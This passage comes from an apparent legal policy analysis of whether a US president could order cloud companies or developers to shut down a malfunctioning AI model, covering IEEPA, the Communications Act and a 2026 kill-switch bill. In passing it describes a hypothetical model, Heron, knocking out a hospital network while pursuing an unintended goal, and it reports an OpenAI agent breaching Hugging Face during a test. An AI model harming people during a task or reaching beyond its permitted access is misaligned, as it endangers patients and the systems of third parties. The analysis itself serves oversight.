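Officials should send the signed order directly to the companies, because until an order is on file at the Federal Register, it binds only people who actually know about it. The 2015 order was on file by 11:15 a.m. on the day President Obama signed it and appeared in print the next day. The 2021 cloud order took six days to appear in print.

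Twenty-four hours is fast for an executive order but realistic if lawyers have prepared a draft and the earlier emergency declaration is still in force. The companies also need enough time to shut off only what the order targets, which Anthropic did not have in June 2026. With a list of accounts, a cloud company could shut down the right machines in minutes.

### If no foreigner is involved

Now suppose Heron malfunctions, with no hackers or stolen copies involved, and shuts down part of a hospital network in Ohio. The developer, the hospital and the data centre are all American.

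The order would fail first on the finding that IEEPA requires. The president could truthfully call the malfunction extraordinary, but could not truthfully say that a substantial part of its source lay abroad. The emergency declared in 2015 would not help because it concerns foreign hacking. The president could declare a new emergency under the National Emergencies Act, which does not require a foreign threat, but that would not make IEEPA's powers available.

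The ban also fails, even if a judge accepted a strained finding about foreign rivals or future theft, because there are no foreign accounts to list. If drafters deleted the word "foreign" and listed the hospital, the order would control a contract between two American companies, and the developer's foreign shareholders probably would not give the president power over that contract.

Without a valid ban, the order's provisions on licensing and evasion would have nothing to apply to, and the president cannot delegate to the Treasury a power he does not have. The report to Congress would be the most awkward to write, because section 1703 requires the president to explain why the circumstances amount to a threat with a foreign source.

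The president could still ask the developer to switch Heron off, and most developers would probably agree while hospitals were failing. If Heron's developer refused, White House lawyers might turn to section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president shut down certain devices that emit radio waves during a national emergency. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says the definition of these devices might cover most data centres. It also says no president has used the section and courts might not accept that reading.

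### What a shutdown law would add

An explicit shutdown law could give the government power over an American model with no foreign link. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, would let the homeland security secretary order a large developer to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The developer would have to comply at once, but could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

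The bill would probably cover Heron if it had pursued a goal that nobody intended, but perhaps not if it had only made a mistake that killed fewer than ten people and cost less than $100 million. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began during such a test. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before the bill was introduced. In late November the bill was still in committee.
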